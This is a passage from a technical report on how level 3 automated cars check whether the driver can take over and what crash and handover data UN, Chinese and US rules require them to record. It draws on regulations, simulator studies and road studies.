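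The road-safety organisation ETSC makes the same objection to level 2 rules that require drivers to stay "visually engaged". ETSC argues in its *Briefing* on hands-off driving that people can face forward while thinking about something else, especially if they believe the car is coping.

Common summaries of gaze, such as the percentage of time spent looking at the centre of the road or the total time with eyes off the road, don't solve this. A driver who looks at the road centre for 54 seconds out of 60 scores 90% on the first measure, whether they are following the traffic or daydreaming. They may have spent the other six seconds on six mirror checks, which would make them better prepared, or on one long look at a phone. Where the driver looked, and in what order, is more informative than either measure. In bends, for instance, drivers' eyes track similar points along the road whether they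 or the system are steering, so a marked departure from that pattern may mean the driver has stopped following the drive. In 2025, TNO, a Dutch research organisation, was still investigating how vehicles could assess situation awareness from gaze.

The meaning of a glance also depends on who is driving. A University of Leeds review of driver attentiveness describes North American level 2 systems that let drivers take both hands off the wheel but monitor them and prompt inattentive ones to look back at the road. The UN has adopted two regulations on driver warnings, one for drowsiness (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*) and one for looking away for too long (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*). A distraction warning makes sense while a person is driving, but in a level 3 car with automated driving active, it would go off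 even when the driver is allowed to look away. A level 3 monitor therefore has to apply a stricter test after a takeover request than before it.

### The availability test in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (consolidated text, March 2023) sets out the test that applies before the system asks the driver to take over. The system may start driving only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available, and it must keep checking these conditions from then on.

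1. **Seat and belt.** The system issues a takeover request if the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second, or if the driver unbuckles the belt.
2. **Signs of availability.** The regulation gives as examples an input to a control that only the driver can use, blinking, eye closure, and conscious movement of the head or body. At least two criteria must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the system must deem the driver unavailable.
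3. **Warning.** As soon as the driver counts as unavailable, or the system can monitor fewer than two criteria, it must give a distinctive warning. The warning continues until the driver takes appropriate action or a takeover request begins.
4. **Takeover request.** If the warning has continued for 15 seconds, the system must issue the request. It may do so earlier.
5. **Escalation.** No later than four seconds into the request, the system must intensify it and, unless the car is standing still, add a warning that the driver can feel.
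6. **Fallback.** If the driver still has not deactivated the system, it must begin the manoeuvre that stops the car, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. A severe failure can bring the manoeuvre forward.

These limits can add up to 55 seconds if a driver falls asleep just after satisfying two criteria. The system may take 30 seconds to deem the driver unavailable, 15 more to issue the request and another ten to begin stopping. A car holding 130 km/h covers almost two kilometres in that time. If the driver climbs out of the seat, the same manoeuvre begins after about 11 seconds, because sensors can detect an empty seat sooner than they can detect sleep. A manufacturer can make the system respond to sleep much faster than the limits require, because the regulation lets the system deem the driver unavailable at any time, and good eyelid tracking should detect closed eyes well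 within 30 seconds.

The limits also affect how far back a record must go. If the system makes the request because the driver is unavailable, the last sign of an available driver may come 45 seconds earlier. A 30-second buffer would then begin after the driver had fallen asleep. Storing the time at which the driver last met each criterion, along with the request, would solve this and take only a few bytes.

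The warning ends when the driver responds, and the availability paragraph sets no limit on how often this can happen. A drowsy driver who stirs each time could therefore respond to many warnings without ever receiving a takeover request. Each warning would look trivial in isolation, so the log needs a count of recent ones.

Requiring two criteria can also provide less protection than the number implies. Suppose each criterion wrongly passes a sleeping driver one time in ten. If the errors are independent, both criteria will fail together one time in a hundred. But blinking and eye closure are measured from the same camera view of the eyes, so a reflection on a pair of glasses could corrupt both, and the combined error would then stay close to one in ten. Sunglasses that block infrared light would make both criteria unusable, though the regulation requires a warning in that case. Pairing a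 head movement with a press of a steering-wheel button would be sounder, although a driver who is quietly reading may do neither for half a minute.

The manufacturer chooses the criteria, justifies them with documented evidence and demonstrates the monitor to a technical service, the testing body that works with the approval authority. The availability paragraph sets time limits but no maximum rate of misses or false alarms. It also requires the system to detect an "appropriate driving position", which none of the four example criteria measures well, because a person can blink and turn their head normally with the seat fully reclined.

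UN experts adopted further amendments to Regulation 157 in September 2026. The amendments concern safety management and activation in more than one territory, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### "Suitably engaged" in the 2026 global rules

Availability is a low standard, meant for a driver who is allowed to read. Before the system hands back control, it needs evidence that the driver has returned to driving, which Regulation 157 calls being attentive. During a takeover request, the system may deactivate once the driver has taken hold of the wheel and meets at least one of three criteria: looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the rear-view mirrors, or moving the head mainly towards the driving task. The force and duration needed to override the steering must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, so a manufacturer can require a firmer input from a driver who is looking away.

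GTR 26 and UN Regulation 185 instead use the term "suitably engaged", which combines contact with the steering wheel and a condition on gaze. A May 2026 proposal on GTR 26, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, worded the condition as gaze directed to "the driving task relevant area", and a companion proposal made the same change to Regulation 185. The singular "area" is awkward because a driver who checks a mirror before moving out from behind an obstacle is attentive under Regulation 157 but could fail a literal reading of the newer text.

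The October 2026 amendments would fix this by accepting several relevant areas, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They would also replace the wheel-contact requirement with one on physical position and add a requirement on the driver's response.

The test should include the driver's physical position because a reclined driver may be unable to press the brake even with a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road. Position is harder to measure than touch, however. Seat sensors only give the position of the seat, and a camera aimed at the face may not see the legs. To confirm that the driver's feet can reach the pedals, a manufacturer would need a wider camera view or would have to infer it from the seat setting and the driver's height. If the response requirement is strict, it is reasonable to drop wheel contact as a legal condition, but the log should still include it because it is inexpensive to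 record and its timing is precise.

The demonstrated response comes closest to testing understanding, but it is also the least defined of the three. If a lorry is blocking the lane, braking or steering around it would be appropriate. On an empty, straight motorway, the right response is to hold the lane, which takes only tiny corrections that the system may still be making itself. To test the driver there, the system would have to release part of the steering and check whether the driver takes it over. The same sponsors' plan for a gradual transfer of control would allow this, so the two proposals probably depend on each other.

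Manufacturers and approval authorities will also have to agree on what counts as proof. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 covers interactions between the system and its users, and how to show that the requirements are met. In October the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### China's requirement from July 2027

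China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, which the industry ministry published on 4 August 2026, uses a third term. It requires level 3 systems to monitor the driver's "takeover capability", according to a report by 蔺 (2026) in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. The standard does not cover automated parking.

"Capability" is broader than "availability". A driver who is awake and belted but has a broken wrist is available under Regulation 157 but may not be capable of taking over. Whether China's rule is stricter in practice depends on the tests behind it. Inspectors will examine the manufacturer's safety file and internal processes, and independent laboratories will run confirmation tests on tracks, on public roads and in simulation. The ministry had said in June that the national standards would build on the global regulation and add more detailed requirements for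 levels 3 and 4, as reported in Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). It also promised stronger rules on user training and information. These may matter as much for readiness as any sensor, because a driver who doesn't know that a takeover request can come has little reason to stay prepared.

### Predicting the takeover instead of rating the driver

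All of these rules rate the driver's present state, but researchers have also tried to predict the takeover itself. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues describe DeepTake, an early model of this type, in *Considering human/machine interactions*. They noted that only a few earlier studies had predicted either takeover time or takeover quality. The accuracy of those models ranged from 61% to 79%, which they judged too low for practical use.

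DeepTake predicts whether the driver will respond to a takeover request, how long they will take, and how well they will drive afterwards. The team ran an experiment in a driving simulator, on a virtual four-lane rural highway with five kinds of takeover situation that participants did not know about in advance. The model's inputs were biometric signals, a survey completed before the drive, the type of non-driving activity and data from the vehicle. A neural network sorted each case into one of two classes for intention to respond, and one of three classes each for response time and driving quality.

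The choice of labels limits what the predictions mean. Takeover time ran from the alarm until the participant pressed two buttons on the steering wheel, which a production car may not require and a driver can do before understanding anything about the road. Takeover quality was based on how far the car deviated sideways when an obstacle blocked its lane. A deviation of 3.5 to 7 metres counted as high quality, more than 7 and up to 10 metres as medium, and less than 3.5 metres as low, because the car had stayed in its lane. A driver who braked firmly and stopped short of the obstacle would therefore be rated low, while one who swerved into the next lane without checking it could be rated high.

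Pakdamanian and colleagues tested the network with tenfold cross-validation, in which a model is trained ten times, each time on nine-tenths of the data, and predicts the remaining tenth. They also compared it with six other models. *Considering human/machine interactions* describes these tests but does not give the scores. In any such test, if data from one participant appear in both the training and the test portions, the model may partly be recognising people, and its results will look better than they would with a new driver.

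The larger difficulty is transferring the method to production cars. Signals from wearable sensors need heavy cleaning to remove the effects of movement, and few buyers will fill in a questionnaire before each trip. Predicting an outcome is still a good idea because it lets a car act early. If the predicted takeover time is longer than the warning the car could give, the car can advise a driver who is reading to put the book down before anything goes wrong.

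### False alarms and misses

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when unready drivers are rare. Suppose a driver is unready at one takeover request in 100, and the monitor flags 95% of unready drivers and wrongly flags 2% of ready ones. Over 10,000 requests, it would flag 95 unready drivers and 198 ready ones. The true share of unready drivers will vary with the car, the road and the hour, but it should be low, since most drivers are awake and earlier warnings will have roused some of the others.

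| | Flagged as unready | Passed as ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver unready | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Driver ready | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms (32%) are correct. If one driver in 1,000 were unready, about one in 22 alarms from the same monitor would be correct. An "unavailable" entry in a crash log is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and an investigator should check it against eyelid and gaze data before concluding that the driver was asleep.

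A manufacturer can make the monitor less sensitive. With a setting that catches 80% of unready drivers and wrongly flags 0.5% of ready ones, there would be about 50 false alarms instead of 198, and 20 misses instead of 5. Which setting is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If the monitor misses a sleeping driver, the car still issues a takeover request and, if the driver doesn't respond, stops itself, possibly in a live lane. A false alarm briefly irritates the driver, but Pakdamanian and colleagues warn that frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress. Frequent alarms may also teach drivers to silence the warning with a reflex movement, which would defeat the availability test.

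Continuous monitoring makes the false-alarm problem harder. If the system assessed the driver every 30 seconds, it would make 120 assessments an hour, and a 2% error rate would produce 2.4 false warnings an hour. Limiting false warnings to one every ten hours would require an error rate of about 0.08%.

Overall accuracy hides all of this. If one driver in 100 were unready, software that labelled everybody ready would be 99% accurate but would miss every unready driver. The weighted F1 score, one of the measures used for DeepTake, has the same weakness. It combines precision and recall for each class but gives more weight to common classes, so the same software would score about 0.985. The DeepTake team also used a table of correct and incorrect results for each class, which would show the failure.

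To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of unready drivers, a tester needs 59 independent cases of unready drivers without a single miss. If one driver in 100 is unready when asked to take over, the tester must collect about 5,900 ordinary takeover requests and use some other method to establish whether each driver was ready. Recruiting tired people is much quicker, but 59 cases from the same three volunteers would provide little evidence about drivers with other faces, glasses or sitting habits.

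## What the law requires cars to record

UN Regulation 157 requires a level 3 car to keep checking its driver, but it doesn't require the car to store what its sensors measured. The required log may list "driver unavailable" as the reason for a takeover request without including the eyelid or gaze data behind it. Other recorder laws also require road images, pedal positions or crash forces, most of which describe the vehicle rather than the person in it.

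To see what each law would preserve, suppose the driver in the example log starts braking 6.0 seconds after the takeover request instead of 5.0. The car then hits the obstacle at 5 m/s, 12.7 seconds after the request. An investigator would want to know why a driver who had steered at 3.4 seconds took another 2.6 seconds to brake.

### The event log in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations text defines a DSSAD by its purpose, which is to let people determine how the system and the driver interacted. Every car approved under the regulation must have one, and it must log at least these events.

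| Event | Reason or detail |
|---|---|
| Activation | None |
| Deactivation | Off switch; steering override; accelerator override while holding the wheel; brake override while holding the wheel |
| Takeover request | Planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver out of the seat or unbelted; system failure; brake override; accelerator override; driver switched on the indicator |
| Driver input reduced or suppressed | None |
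| Emergency manoeuvre | Start; end |
| Stopping manoeuvre after no response or a severe failure | Start |
| Crash | Detected collision; signal that triggers the event data recorder |
| Severe failure | Of the system; of the vehicle |
| Lane change | Start; end; abandonment |
| Intentional lane crossing | Start; end |

The log records the reason for a takeover request separately from the cause of a deactivation, so it shows whether a driver turned the wheel in response to a request or unprompted. In the example crash, the log would contain a takeover request for an unplanned event, followed by a deactivation through steering override. It would not have to contain the driver's glance at the road, hands on the wheel or late braking.

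Some of the listed reasons can also make takeover times misleading. Braking deactivates the system only if the driver is holding the wheel. A driver who brakes without holding it gets a takeover request instead, with "brake override" as the reason. That driver acted before the request, so a short gap between request and deactivation doesn't measure how fast they react to warnings. Average takeover times should therefore exclude requests that follow a pedal override or use of the indicator.

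The regulation uses the reason "driver unavailable" for a request to take over whether the driver has fallen asleep or the system has lost sight of their eyes and has fewer than two usable signs of availability. The list of events to record also omits the warning that comes before such a request, so repeated warnings to a drowsy driver would not appear in the required log.

Two of the less prominent entries give some evidence of what the driver wanted. "Driver input reduced or suppressed" shows that the driver tried to do something and the system limited it, although the regulation doesn't require the entry to name the control. The other entry is the start of a lane change. The car must keep it if an override follows within five seconds, in which case the driver may have objected to the manoeuvre. Otherwise the car must keep it only if an event such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre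 or an abandoned lane change follows within 30 seconds.

Each entry must also be traceable to the software version in use at the time, which lets an investigator account for updates to the availability test.

### How far off a takeover time can be

Regulation 157 requires a date and a time in whole seconds for each entry, accurate to within one second. A takeover time is the difference between two such timestamps, so the errors can add up.

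In the example, 3.6 seconds pass between the request and the deactivation. If the first timestamp is one second late and the second is one second early, the measured interval is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 seconds. If the errors run the other way, it is 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 seconds. Because the log uses whole seconds, the recorded interval would be two, three, four or five seconds. An investigator who reads "four seconds" can conclude only that the true interval was between two and six seconds, a four-second range in which a car at 25 m/s travels 100 metres.

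This is the worst case the regulation permits, and most cars should do better. Both timestamps normally come from the same clock, so if it is 0.8 seconds fast for the request, it will be 0.8 seconds fast for the deactivation too, and the error cancels out. The main remaining error comes from dropping the decimals, which would turn 3.6 seconds into either three or four.

Even that error largely averages out over many handovers. If requests are equally likely to fall at any point within a second, an interval of 3.6 seconds will be logged as four seconds in 60% of cases and three in 40%, which averages to 3.6. A log in whole seconds can therefore give a good average for a fleet even though it measures any one handover poorly.

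The regulation deals better with the order of events, because the log must show which entry came first even when several share a timestamp. If a car crashes within a second of the system's deactivation, an investigator can tell that the driver had control at impact, but not whether they had held it for 0.1 or 0.9 seconds.

### Storage and retrieval under Regulation 157

The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity. The manufacturer has to document how much the recorder holds, and once it is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote in the United Nations text, experts were considering 2,500 timestamps, to correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. A routine handover produces at least three entries (activation, request and deactivation), so a commuter who used the system ten times a day would fill a log of that size in 83 days. This would make little difference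 to a crash investigation that starts promptly, but a driver who disputes a traffic offence four months later could find that the relevant entries have been overwritten.

The entries must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests, and they must be readable when the car's main power supply has failed. They must be readable through the standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. The regulation also requires protection against tampering, including deletion.

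If a car has an event data recorder, the port must also provide, alongside the crash data, the DSSAD events from at least the 30 seconds before the crash trigger. If there were no DSSAD events in that time, it must provide at least the last activation and deactivation since the car was switched on. Someone who took over 40 seconds before a crash would therefore still appear as the driver.

Where national law requires it, this combined readout omits the date and time and gives each event's distance from the crash trigger instead. For the example, the readout would place the request about 12.7 seconds before the crash and the deactivation about 9.1 seconds before it, subject to the same timing errors. That protects the driver's privacy at almost no cost to a reconstruction. (Who may obtain the data is a question for national law.)

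### The limits of the event data recorder

UN Regulation 160, published in the EU's Official Journal as 2021/1215, covers the event data recorder in cars and vans. The recorder continuously overwrites a temporary buffer and saves its contents when triggered, typically by an airbag deployment or a speed change of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The saved data cover the last five seconds before the impact and include speed, accelerator, brake and steering. The regulation also requires the recorder to note when a sensor has failed, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a missing brake signal for a driver who didn't brake. The same rule would be useful for a log of driver availability.

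In the example crash, this record would begin 7.7 seconds after the takeover request. By then, the driver has been braking for 1.7 seconds and the car has slowed from 25 to 20 m/s. Anyone who saw only these data would see the driver braking steadily until the impact and would have no reason to suspect a late response.

Combining the crash data with the DSSAD log helps, but leaves a gap of about four seconds between the deactivation and the first crash data. The driver's hesitation falls in that gap, so neither record would show whether the driver pressed the accelerator, tried to steer into the next lane or did nothing.

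The trigger also limits what cars record. A car that hits a pedestrian may not slow down enough to reach the threshold, and a handover that ends in a near miss produces no record.

The UN group responsible postponed deciding what this recorder should store in automated vehicles until it had analysed the overlap with DSSAD rules, and it also left open how to protect the data from fire, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In June 2026 governments and manufacturers still disagreed about how often the recorder should sample data, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A successor group was due to meet for the first time on 30 November. The Netherlands proposed that it draft requirements for automated vehicles and examine more sensitive triggers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The previous group's timetable, in GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, put the next two stages of work in March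 2027 and November 2028.

### GTR 26 and UN Regulation 185

The 2026 global rules describe the DSSAD differently from Regulation 157, which presents it as a way to determine how the system and the driver interacted. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes it as a vehicle capability that monitors the performance of the automated driving system. This suits rules that also cover driverless vehicles, but it makes the driver less central to the record.

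#### Events and time series

The new DSSAD keeps two kinds of data. It stores a time-stamped record whenever certain events occur, including activation, deactivation, fallback responses and exits from the operational design domain. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, it also saves a time series of repeated measurements, including the car's movements and information from its sensors.

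The car saves measurements from before and after an impact, so a bad handover can be studied in detail if it ends in a crash. Without a crash, only the time-stamped events remain, and they look the same for a bad handover as for a smooth one. The new rules should therefore improve crash investigations much more than they improve knowledge of ordinary takeovers.

#### Images before and after the trigger

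The time series must include visual images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The drafts sent to governments early in 2026 left blank whether images were mandatory. The UN recorder group agreed to enter "mandatory", and proposals in April made that correction for both the global technical regulation and the UN regulation, according to their GlobalAutoRegs entries. A GlobalAutoRegs summary dated 10 June lists the same interval among the final changes to the global text.

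In the example crash, the images would begin 5.7 seconds after the request, about a third of a second before the driver braked. They would show what the obstacle was and whether the next lane was free, so an investigator could judge whether the car could have steered around the obstacle. They would not show what the driver was looking at. Images from the seven seconds after the impact could show a second collision, or someone stepping out of the car into traffic.

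#### Retrieval and display

Regulation 157 relies on the car's diagnostic port. The newer guidance also allows storage outside the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but wherever the data is stored, it must be available through an interface that follows a public standard. Off-board storage protects the record from fire and memory chip damage, provided that the car sent the data before losing its connection.

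The guidance also gives the user some access to the record. If a vehicle has controls for manual driving, its display must be able to show the activation and deactivation data. Access to the timestamps may be restricted to comply with data protection law. A driver who couldn't see the timestamps would know that the system had been on and then off, but couldn't tell from the display who was driving when a speed camera flashed at 14:32.

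#### Legal status

UN Regulation 185 is still in the six-month objection period that began with the notification of 30 July 2026. According to the UN, it would enter into force on the day it is adopted, except in countries that have objected or have announced that they won't yet apply it. The regulation covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and two categories of light vehicle, L6 and L7 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

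GTR 26 has similar technical content but belongs to a different treaty, the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States and China. It places no direct obligation on carmakers. Each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national law, and a country that can't must explain why in writing. Until Regulation 185 enters into force, Regulation 157 remains the UN recorder rule for a level 3 car with automated lane keeping.

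### China's GB 44497-2024

China's mandatory national standard for DSSADs, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the new global rules, it requires both a log of events, including activation, deactivation and takeover requests, and data saved around a collision.

The standard is two years older than GB 44721-2026, which will require level 3 cars to monitor the driver's takeover capability. An investigator looking into a missed takeover request would want the result of that monitoring more than almost any other data from the car. If the recorder keeps only the request and the lack of a response, investigators will get little use from the new monitoring.

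A carmaker that sells the same model in China and Europe has to record the data on two legal lists, which were written at different times. The simplest solution is probably a single recorder that stores everything on either list, which would give investigators in both markets more data than their own law requires.

### The United States

The United States has no federal requirement for a DSSAD. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates what an event data recorder must store if a car has one, but doesn't require manufacturers to fit one. A December 2024 NHTSA rule was to lengthen the pre-crash record from five seconds to 20 and raise the sampling rate from two to ten samples a second. In the example crash, this longer record would start 7.3 seconds before the takeover request. It would show the pedals and steering during the gap in the European recorder's data, but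 not the request or whether the person or the system was driving.

In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January, NHTSA asked whether the draft of GTR 26 was technically feasible and whether it conflicted with US safety standards. The agency has since turned to voluntary guidance. On 31 July it invited comments on a list of possible chapters, including one on data monitoring, capture, reporting and governance. Comments close on 31 July 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA separately requires companies to report certain incidents, but that duty begins after the event and doesn't specify which signals the car must store.

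For now, how much detail a US car records about a handover depends largely on its manufacturer, so two cars with the same level 3 feature could preserve very different evidence of the same mistake.

### Near-miss triggers

The longest-running argument about the new rules has been over what should trigger the recording of a time series. Collisions are an obvious trigger, but they are rare, and a driver who narrowly avoids one has shown much the same weakness as a driver who crashes. The dataset that Chen and Hynd helped to develop for the UK was meant for explaining near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as crashes.

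The European Commission wanted to use time to collision as a trigger. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists three Commission proposals on it between 5 November and 2 December 2025. A few days before the first proposal, OICA, the international carmakers' association, and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, submitted a joint position on the idea. The April 2026 summary of the guidance gives collisions as its example of a trigger and does not mention time to collision.

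The example log shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. In the original version, where the driver brakes at 5.0 seconds and stops 21 metres short, time to collision starts at ten seconds and has fallen to five when braking begins. While the car slows at 3 m/s², the gap to the obstacle at speed *v* is 20.8 + *v*²/6 metres. Dividing by *v* gives the time to collision:

20.8/*v* + *v*/6

This reaches its minimum of 3.7 seconds at about 11 m/s. A trigger set at three seconds would not record this handover, even though braking one second later would have caused a crash. A trigger set at four seconds would record it, but would also record many ordinary cases of drivers braking for a queue.

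One of the Commission's proposals used a "Euclidean" time to collision, based on the straight-line distance between two vehicles. This could detect a vehicle approaching from the side, but it would also react to harmless overtaking. For example, a car might be gaining at 10 m/s on a lorry in the next lane, 10 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side. The straight-line distance is 10.6 metres and shrinking at 9.4 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 1.1 seconds, although the car will pass without touching the lorry. The Commission also proposed a predicted version, which would presumably avoid this error by projecting both vehicles' paths.

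In October 2026, the Commission presented research on the measure based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US naturalistic driving study. According to GlobalAutoRegs, time to collision scored 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. The distance to the vehicle ahead did slightly better, at 0.883. These scores are respectable for comparing groups of drives but less encouraging for a trigger, because a car spends thousands of hours in normal driving for every crash, and even a low error rate would produce far more false triggers than real ones.

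In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the industry groups OICA and CLEPA object that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for data that a heavy vehicle must keep for several months. They also consider the vehicle's last stop and the activation of its safety systems to be unreliable signs of a crash. They would rely on a detected collision, supplemented by the airbag system or a new independent trigger.

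If a camera takes four 200-kilobyte images a second, the 14 seconds around a trigger would produce 56 images, or about 11 megabytes. Ten triggers a day would add up to about 20 gigabytes in six months, and several cameras would multiply that. Twenty gigabytes is a small amount for a phone but a significant amount for memory that has to survive a crash.

Almost all of that burden comes from the images, though. Ten driver and vehicle signals would take 8,000 bytes per handover, so a car could save them for a thousand takeover requests in eight megabytes. The best trigger for studying handovers would be the takeover request, because it needs no threshold and would preserve good takeovers as well as bad ones. Cars could still save images only for collisions.

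### Precision, privacy and cost

Governments and industry also disagreed about how precise the data should be. In February 2026 the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK submitted a joint proposal on detected objects and the precision of recorded values. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists it next to an agreed text on data intervals. OICA and CLEPA had sent comments on the recording interval the day before the joint proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Precision can decide a case because, if the log records a neighbouring car's position only to the nearest five metres, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the driver had room to change lanes.

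The most detailed public objections come from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States. In its response to NHTSA, it complained that the draft of GTR 26 would give "authorized entities" access to DSSAD data without defining them or specifying what legal process they must follow. It also objected to showing some of the data, including location, on the infotainment screen. That would turn an entertainment system into a regulated component and could reveal a driver's movements to anyone else who uses the car. The guidance on displays mentions only activation and deactivation, which would reveal much less.

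The Alliance also worries about litigation. US courts can compel companies to hand over a wider range of documents than courts in most other countries can, and the Alliance argues that recorder data, safety documentation and incident reports would together amount to extensive evidence against manufacturers. This is a weak reason to record less, because the same log can clear a manufacturer, for instance by showing that the takeover request came in good time and the driver ignored it. Without a log, the manufacturer may have to rely on skid marks and the driver's memory to show this.

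Its privacy argument is stronger for the driver camera. Illinois and Texas have laws on biometric data, and more than 20 states treat such data as sensitive and require explicit consent. A manufacturer that stored gaze data from every journey could face different obligations each time the car crossed a state border. Saving gaze data only around the time of a takeover request would reduce this problem but not remove it.

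On cost, the Alliance points out that quantitative data was lacking by the draft's own account. It wants a full cost-benefit analysis before any US rule, and a phased introduction. Despite these objections, it urged the United States to vote for GTR 26, because it expects a common global text to cost less than a different rule in each market.

Governments have not settled everything a car should record. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UK paper from September 2026 raises the question of what a vehicle should record after it reaches a mitigated risk condition, including when the stop followed a failed handover. If the car has stopped in a live lane, someone on board may still be trying to drive it away, and whether they succeed is part of the same event.

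### What each rule preserves about the user

The last column applies each rule to the example crash, in which the driver brakes at 6.0 seconds and the impact comes at 12.7.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | User signals it covers | What it would preserve of the example crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Changes of control and their causes; takeover requests and their reasons; suppressed input | The request and the steering override, in whole seconds |
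| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Regulation 185 in its objection period; GTR 26 awaiting national laws | Activation, deactivation and fallback responses; road images as context | The deactivation, and images from 5.7 s after the request |
| GB 44497-2024 (China) | In force | Activation, deactivation and takeover requests | The request, the deactivation and data from around the impact |
| UN Regulation 160 (EU 2021/1215) | In force | Pedals, steering and seat belt | Braking from 7.7 s after the request |
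| US federal rules | No DSSAD requirement; event data recorder optional | Pedals and other vehicle data, if the car has a recorder | The last seconds of braking, but not who had been driving |

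## Collecting handover data in simulators, test vehicles and everyday driving

No recorder rule now in force requires cars to record the driver's gaze after a takeover request, so researchers who want this data have to collect it themselves.

Researchers choose a method mainly by whether they want to know what causes something or how often it happens. To find out whether a longer warning leads to steadier steering, they have to give different warnings to similar drivers in the same situation, which is easy in a simulator and nearly impossible in ordinary traffic. To find out how often people fall asleep with the automated system on, they have to record drivers on their own everyday trips for weeks without intervening.

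| Method | What researchers can vary | What they can record | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Hazard, warning, traffic, weather | Gaze, posture, every control input, in identical situations | No real danger; unfamiliar controls; sickness |
| Hidden-driver car | Timing and type of request | Gaze, posture and comments in real traffic | A human imitates the system, and not always in the same way |
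| Test track | Request and a staged hazard | Inputs and movement of a real car | Drivers expect a test; no ordinary traffic |
| Public-road pilot | Route, type of participant, permitted activities | Vehicle logs, cabin video, interviews | Safety drivers, trained participants, unfinished systems |
| Naturalistic study | Almost nothing | Weeks or months of ordinary use | Volunteers; very few dangerous events; uncertain causes |

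### Simulators and practice effects

In a simulator, researchers can stage the same emergency for every driver without hurting anyone. In most simulator studies, each driver takes part once, for less than an hour. Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people drive the same half-hour commute on five consecutive days for *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (2019). Drivers could use Level 3 automation for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway. They normally got a warning to prepare 60 seconds before the handover and a takeover request ten seconds before it. On Thursday, bad weather triggered an emergency handover with only the ten-second request.

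Drivers spent about a third of the automated period looking at the road on Monday, but less than a fifth by Friday. Their steering improved during the week. On Monday they drifted more than two metres to the left, on average, within seconds of taking over, and they were typically still out of their lane ten seconds later. On Tuesday and Wednesday they took about eight seconds to get back into it, and on Thursday and Friday they stayed in it. A study that ended on Monday would have made drivers seem more attentive during automation, and worse at taking over, than they were by the end of the week.

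It is less clear whether the drivers had become better at taking over or had just got used to steering a simulator that doesn't move. A second group driving the whole route by hand all week would have helped to separate these explanations. Steering was steadiest right after Thursday's emergency. Large and colleagues attribute this to heightened arousal, but Thursday was also the fourth day of practice.

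Participants could bring anything they liked to do in the car. Most used their phones, some worked on laptops, and a few slept. A simulator cannot show whether they would do the same at motorway speed in a real car. Three of the 52 recruits dropped out with simulator sickness, and most participants were university staff or postgraduates.

### Hidden-driver cars and test tracks

In a hidden-driver or "Wizard of Oz" car, a hidden person drives while the participant uses what looks like an automated system. Researchers can use it in real traffic without a working level 3 car. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues used this method in Dutch traffic jams during one week of November 2024. The participant sat in the back behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a television showing the road ahead. A professional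 driver in the front imitated the system, and an experimenter beside the participant triggered the takeover requests from a concealed keyboard.

The analysis covers eight driving assessors, who train driving examiners. They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. They also took over 43 times without a request, mostly because the system left large gaps or held up other traffic. When a request came, they checked their mirrors and looked for the reason, and they were puzzled when they couldn't find one.

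The set-up limits what these results can show. Participants "took over" by pressing two buttons, after which the hidden driver carried on driving, so the study did not record how well they would have steered. The 88 requests came in just under ten hours, about one every seven minutes. Someone who expects another request that soon has little reason to get absorbed in a book. The information sheet also told participants that the car was a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle. Four experimenters ran the sessions and judged by eye when, for instance, the gap ahead had grown to five seconds. The mix of requests varied noticeably between experimenters.

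Driving assessors are also trained never to stop watching the road, and one of them attributed his alertness to his profession. Bazilinskyy and colleagues use the assessors' behaviour as a standard for driving-test candidates, not to predict how ordinary drivers will behave, which seems right.

They also review earlier road studies of takeover requests. In one, which used a partly hidden driver, people responded faster than in simulators. In two others, takeover times fell over repeated rides, much as steering improved in the five-day simulator study. Another study found that drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to their normal pattern of looking at the road ahead. That is longer than the ten-second minimum warning under UN Regulation 157, so a recording that stops when the driver takes the wheel will miss much of the period when attention is still recovering.

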